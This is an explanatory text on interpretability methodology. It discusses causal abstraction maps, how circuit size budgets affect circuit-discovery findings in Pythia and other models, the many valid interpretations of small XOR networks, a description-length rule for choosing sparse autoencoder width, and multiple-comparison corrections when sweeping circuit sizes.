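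This is the best evidence that a flexible map can reveal something about a trained network, but it does not show which algorithm the network uses. In the experiment with *p*, *q* and *r*, the test inputs were also new, yet both algorithms fitted both networks. Sutter and colleagues also did not try a rival algorithm on the sentences with new names.

Geiger and colleagues, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem and connect it to an old debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect, but the theorem shows that this is not enough.

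They are still willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every implementation explains much. Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair matches and then the final answer, without separately computing whether the second pair matches. Comparing the two stored values recovers the missing result, so a relabelling turns this circuit into the one that stores both comparisons. Many people would feel that the circuit does not really use the algorithm that makes both comparisons.

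Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. An arbitrary map is unlikely to support such predictions, because nothing ensures that it will assign the right values to new kinds of input.

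*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as rules about which vowels can occur together. This would exclude arbitrary hypotheses, but a flexible enough map could still fit a linguistic rule to a network that does not follow it.

### A positive result with its map attached

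*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment, so in principle the map is part of the claim. Researchers drop this qualification when they shorten the result to "the network computes equality in layer 1".

In the hierarchical equality task, a rotation of the first layer yields separate subspaces for the two comparisons, and swapping their values between inputs changes the output as predicted. Rotations of the third layer do this much less well. These results hold whatever a more flexible map can do. They show where the comparisons are available in linear form, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit them with linear tools. The third layer may still encode the comparisons nonlinearly.

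In the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a nonlinear map at layer 12 can control which name the model produces, even for names absent from the map's training. No map worked for new names on the untrained model, so training has given the model some structure that carries over between names. It is still unclear whether the model computes which person is giving as a separate step. Settling that requires testing a rival algorithm with the same maps and the same new names.

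## What comparing several sizes can reveal

A budget sweep repeats an analysis at several size budgets to show how the result changes. The change may reflect something about the network, but it can also come from the search procedure or chance.

### What can happen to a finding

Suppose a researcher finds that an attention head belongs to a circuit, then repeats the search at other sizes.

| Outcome as the budget grows | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
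|---|---|---|
| The finding persists | It doesn't depend on the budget within this range | The method can't drop a component once it has included it, or every search shares the same flaw |
| It appears only above some size | Smaller explanations had no room for it | The larger search tried more candidates, or the smaller one missed it by chance |
| It disappears | It was a side effect of a tight budget | Larger random controls are harder to beat, or added components interfere |
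| A different finding replaces it | A larger budget allows a better account | The search chose differently between equally good options |

The second outcome occurred in code models, where specific circuits appeared with 40 candidates but not with 12. Two sizes may be too few, because a finding can disappear and come back, as the general latents in some text-embedding dictionaries did.

Chance alone can make a finding seem to depend on size. Suppose a circuit has the same modest effect at two sizes, and each test has a 30% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, 21% of such studies will detect the effect only at the larger size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly warns that a significant result under one ablation method but not another doesn't show that the methods disagree. To claim that size matters, a researcher should directly test the difference in effect between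 sizes.

### Why a ranked list can't show replacement

EAP ranks every edge only once, so an edge that joins the circuit always stays in it as *k* grows. Staying in is therefore not evidence that the edge is important. The same is true of greedy addition, and of ACDC when a researcher takes circuits of different sizes from a single record of deletions.

Suppose component A has a faithfulness of 0.5 alone, while B and C have 0.1 each alone but 0.9 together. The best circuit of one component is A, and the best circuit of two is B and C. A ranked list would return A and then A with B or C, because only a new search at the larger size could drop A.

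Running ACDC again with a new threshold and retraining a pruning mask with a new penalty are examples of fresh searches. Their results can differ by chance as well as because of size, so the researcher should repeat the search several times at each size. Disagreement between circuits of different sizes is evidence of replacement only if it is greater than the disagreement between repeated searches at one size.

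### Different circuits for rare and common words

If two searches return different circuits, the network may still have only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by varying only the words in a task. Each prompt lists five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five. The model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the bands range from fairly rare to very common. A fifth condition mixes the bands.

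The researchers ran ACDC on three new samples of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. To see what the edges found in only one condition do, they added them to the core edges found in all five and measured the gain in accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on other bands |
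|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. A researcher could take these results as evidence that the model has mechanisms specific to rare words.

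Circuit size is a simpler explanation for the difference in transfer. The researchers used the same ACDC threshold for every word-frequency band, and in the largest model it kept 3.2% of edges for the rarest band but 2.5% for the most common. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

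The last two columns of the table are better evidence against special machinery. Edges that ACDC found for only one band helped almost as much on the others, while the same number of random edges added less than 0.03. Only 1–2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three samples, so most of them depended on the sample. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands, the output of those four models followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from one band.

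These tests depend on keeping only the edges the search selected. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which also keeps every other outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Keeping these extra edges raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which would have hidden how incomplete the core was. It also means the circuit can use more edges than the reported number.

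The conclusion held at several circuit sizes. Moving to a neighbouring ACDC threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two or three but changed the ratio between the two gains by at most 5.5 percentage points. Circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients at ten sizes were at most 4.6 points more accurate on their own band than on others, and sometimes less accurate.

The same tests can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model must copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

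Edges in the Pythia models may still make a small specialised contribution. The gain on an edge's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 points larger than on other bands, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The researchers attribute this difference to the ablation method because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But in the three largest models, adding the edges under zero ablation raised accuracy by less than half a point, so there was almost no gain to compare between bands. When they replaced activations with averages instead, the difference in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not statistically significant.

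Transfer also can't rule out redundant mechanisms. If a model has two routes that can each copy any word, a circuit containing either one will work in every frequency band. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with redundancy, so the evidence against specialisation by word frequency is stronger than the evidence for a single mechanism.

### One circuit for two tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes the opposite mistake, in which a single circuit combines two mechanisms. The paper reports circuits for addition, for entity binding, and for an equal mixture of the two tasks. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Every circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

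| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed one works on both. About 98% of its edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits. High faithfulness at one size therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. For the same pair of tasks, plain EAP produced a mixed circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding.

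The researchers then looked for different mechanisms within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as word order or the number of people, and tested circuits from one variant on another. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for seven.

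One of the seven pairs is name completion with ordinary names and with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 Small, the circuit from ordinary names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit from labels had 0.60 on ordinary names, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary names' own circuit. This pair failed in both directions in all three models.

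The other cases are less clear. One of the seven failures exceeded its noise threshold by only 0.6 points (5.9 against 5.3). The threshold also doesn't account for how much a circuit would change if the researchers repeated the search on new prompts, and the Pythia study found that circuits change considerably. A one-way failure could just mean that one variant needs more edges than the other.

Structural overlap alone doesn't distinguish circuits that work on each other's prompts from circuits that don't. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, and the Pythia-1.4B circuits that mostly worked on each other's words had an average overlap of 0.37. The comparison is rough because the methods and sizes differ, but it shows why researchers need to test circuits on each other's prompts.

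### Could another size have separated the mechanisms?

The study of mixed circuits doesn't test whether a different size would have separated the two tasks, but the search method makes this unlikely. The method averages each edge's score over all the prompts before ranking the edges. For an equal mixture of tasks A and B, the score is

$$s(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_A(e) + s_B(e)\right)$$

Suppose task A uses two edges with scores of 10 and 8, and task B uses two others with scores of 6 and 4. On the mixture of the two tasks, these scores halve to 5, 4, 3 and 2. A two-edge circuit contains only A's mechanism, and a four-edge circuit contains both. Faithfulness rises as the budget grows from two edges to four, so a researcher could easily conclude that a single mechanism needs four edges. If the scores for A were 10 and 6 and those for B were 8 and 4, even the two-edge circuit would contain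 one edge from each task.

Running a new search at each size has the same limitation, because each search still returns one circuit for all the prompts. A sweep could reveal the problem if the researcher scored each prompt separately and saw that the two-edge circuit worked on half of them and failed on the rest. Averaging the scores over prompts would hide this split.

To solve this, the researchers record which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar edges, and search for circuits within each cluster. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, at least 87% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random clusters. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random ones.

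The number of clusters is another budget. A standard statistical rule for choosing it typically returned ten clusters for data with only two or three variants of one task. The researchers therefore set it to the number of variants, which they already knew but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Circuit searches cover only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this limit by studying networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes *A* xor *B*.

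Eighty-five circuits in the network computed exclusive or (XOR) perfectly on their own. Labeling the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, in every way consistent with their activations, gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. A second analysis started from two candidate algorithms. One checks for "*A* or *B*" and "not both", and the other for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*". Both fitted the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they could be placed in it in 159 ways.

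As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

The counts include some near-duplicates. In an example network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one algorithm uses "*A* or *B*" and "not both", while another uses "neither" and "both". The two algorithms can use the same two neurons, with only the meanings of high and low activation reversed. Two interpretations of one circuit in that network differ only in what the output neuron would do if both of its inputs were 0, which never happens. A researcher could force that combination to find out which interpretation is right.

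Even without these duplicates, fixing the size would not leave a single explanation. One circuit in the example network has 24 interpretations, all with the same neurons and connections, so limiting the number of components can't narrow them down. Several circuits can also have the same size, as when a network has three identical copies of a mechanism and the budget allows only one. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

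They suggest that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, because several could be equally useful. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Their networks are far smaller than language models, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. But when they tested a larger network than their others, one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

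### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the size of an SAE, based on their count of the bits needed to transmit a network's activations. If the receiver already has the SAE's decoder, the sender only has to identify each active latent and give its value. With *L*₀ active latents on average, a dictionary of *D* latents and *B* bits for each value, the description length is at most about

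$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The rule chooses the SAE with the shortest description among those whose error is below a set limit. This invented example compares three SAEs with the same error, using 7 bits per value:

| Dictionary width | Active latents | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 16,384 | 60 | 21 | 1,260 |
| 1,048,576 | 50 | 27 | 1,350 |

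The widest dictionary has the fewest active latents, but the rule selects the middle one because identifying each latent in the widest takes so many bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits by comparing SAEs with equal error. Latents in very wide dictionaries looked like whole digits from the data, while those in narrow ones looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share, and these seem the most useful of the three kinds of latents.

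The rule can also determine whether a dictionary should have a compound latent. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. The dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has fewer active latents on average. But if the features are independent, the two separate latents take 0.94 bits per input and the three take 0.95, so the rule selects the separate latents. If both features occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents take only 0.69 bits, so the rule selects them instead.

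The main difficulty is that the rule requires nearly equal errors, which SAEs of different sizes rarely have. In the stitching experiments, the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary had an error of 2.72 and the widest had an error of 1.14. With 7 bits per value, the formula gives 584 bits for the narrowest and 1,035 for the widest. Without a limit on error, the rule would select the narrowest, which reconstructs the activations worst.

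A researcher could also charge for the bits needed to correct the error. If the error were Gaussian noise spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 numbers, the widest dictionary's lower error would save

$$\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2\frac{2.72}{1.14} \approx 482 \text{ bits}$$

This is slightly more than the 452 extra bits the widest dictionary needs for its latents, so that dictionary would give the shortest description. The best size therefore depends on how the researcher treats error. A researcher who fixes a limit on error is still setting a budget, in the form of a fidelity target. The shortest description of the activations may also not be the one that best matches what the network does with them.

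### How picking the best size creates false findings

A researcher who tries several sizes and reports the best one has several chances to be wrong. If no real effect exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in *m* independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

If circuits of several sizes are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% for two sizes, 26% for six and 40% for ten. Circuits of neighbouring sizes usually share components, so their tests are not independent and the true chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

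Picking the best-scoring size also exaggerates the effect. Suppose circuits of ten sizes all have a true faithfulness of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 0.78.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of sizes tried. With six sizes, a result needs a *p*-value of about 0.0083 or less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each circuit with 100 random ones of equal size, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even a circuit that beat all 100 could not pass the correction for six sizes, which would require at least 119 random circuits.

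Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts removes the exaggeration if the researcher uses those prompts only once. In the Pythia study, the researchers chose the ACDC threshold with one set of prompts and measured the final circuits on another.

### A sweep with controls

For example, a researcher could combine these checks to find the components behind a model's preference for one answer. They would decide in advance to try six sizes and report the smallest circuit that passes the correction. They would divide the prompts into one set for finding circuits, one for choosing the size and one for the final test.

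A fresh search is run at each size, and the resulting circuit is compared with 999 random sets that have the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. The search is repeated four times on different samples of prompts. The fourth column gives the average share of the circuit's components that reappear in these repeats, and the last column gives the average share that reappear in searches at the next size.

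| Components | Faithfulness | *p*-value | Reappear at the same size | Reappear at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.210 | 45% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.030 | 60% | 63% |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.001 | 85% | 88% |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 82% | 45% |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.002 | 80% | 83% |
| 128 | 0.78 | 0.020 | 75% | – |

With the correction, the smallest circuit that passes has 16 components, not the eight the researcher would otherwise have reported. They test this circuit once on the final set of prompts and find a faithfulness of 0.62, which is the figure to report instead of 0.66.

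The 128-component circuit has the highest faithfulness in the table, although the finding could seem to disappear at this size because the circuit no longer passes the correction. The *p*-value rises because random sets of 128 components also do fairly well, which makes the comparison harder to pass.

Increasing the circuit from 32 components to 64 seems to replace many of the original components rather than only add to them. Only 45% of the original 32 reappear in the larger circuit, although it has room for all of them. About 82% reappear when the researcher repeats the search at 32, so the random sample of prompts is unlikely to explain the change.

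The two circuits could still be alternative routes to the same answer. To check, the researcher can remove the components that are only in the first circuit from the intact model, then do the same for those only in the second, again starting from the intact model, and finally remove both groups together. If the model keeps its preference after either group is removed alone but loses it when both groups are removed together, it probably has two routes, and the search switched from one to the other as the budget grew.
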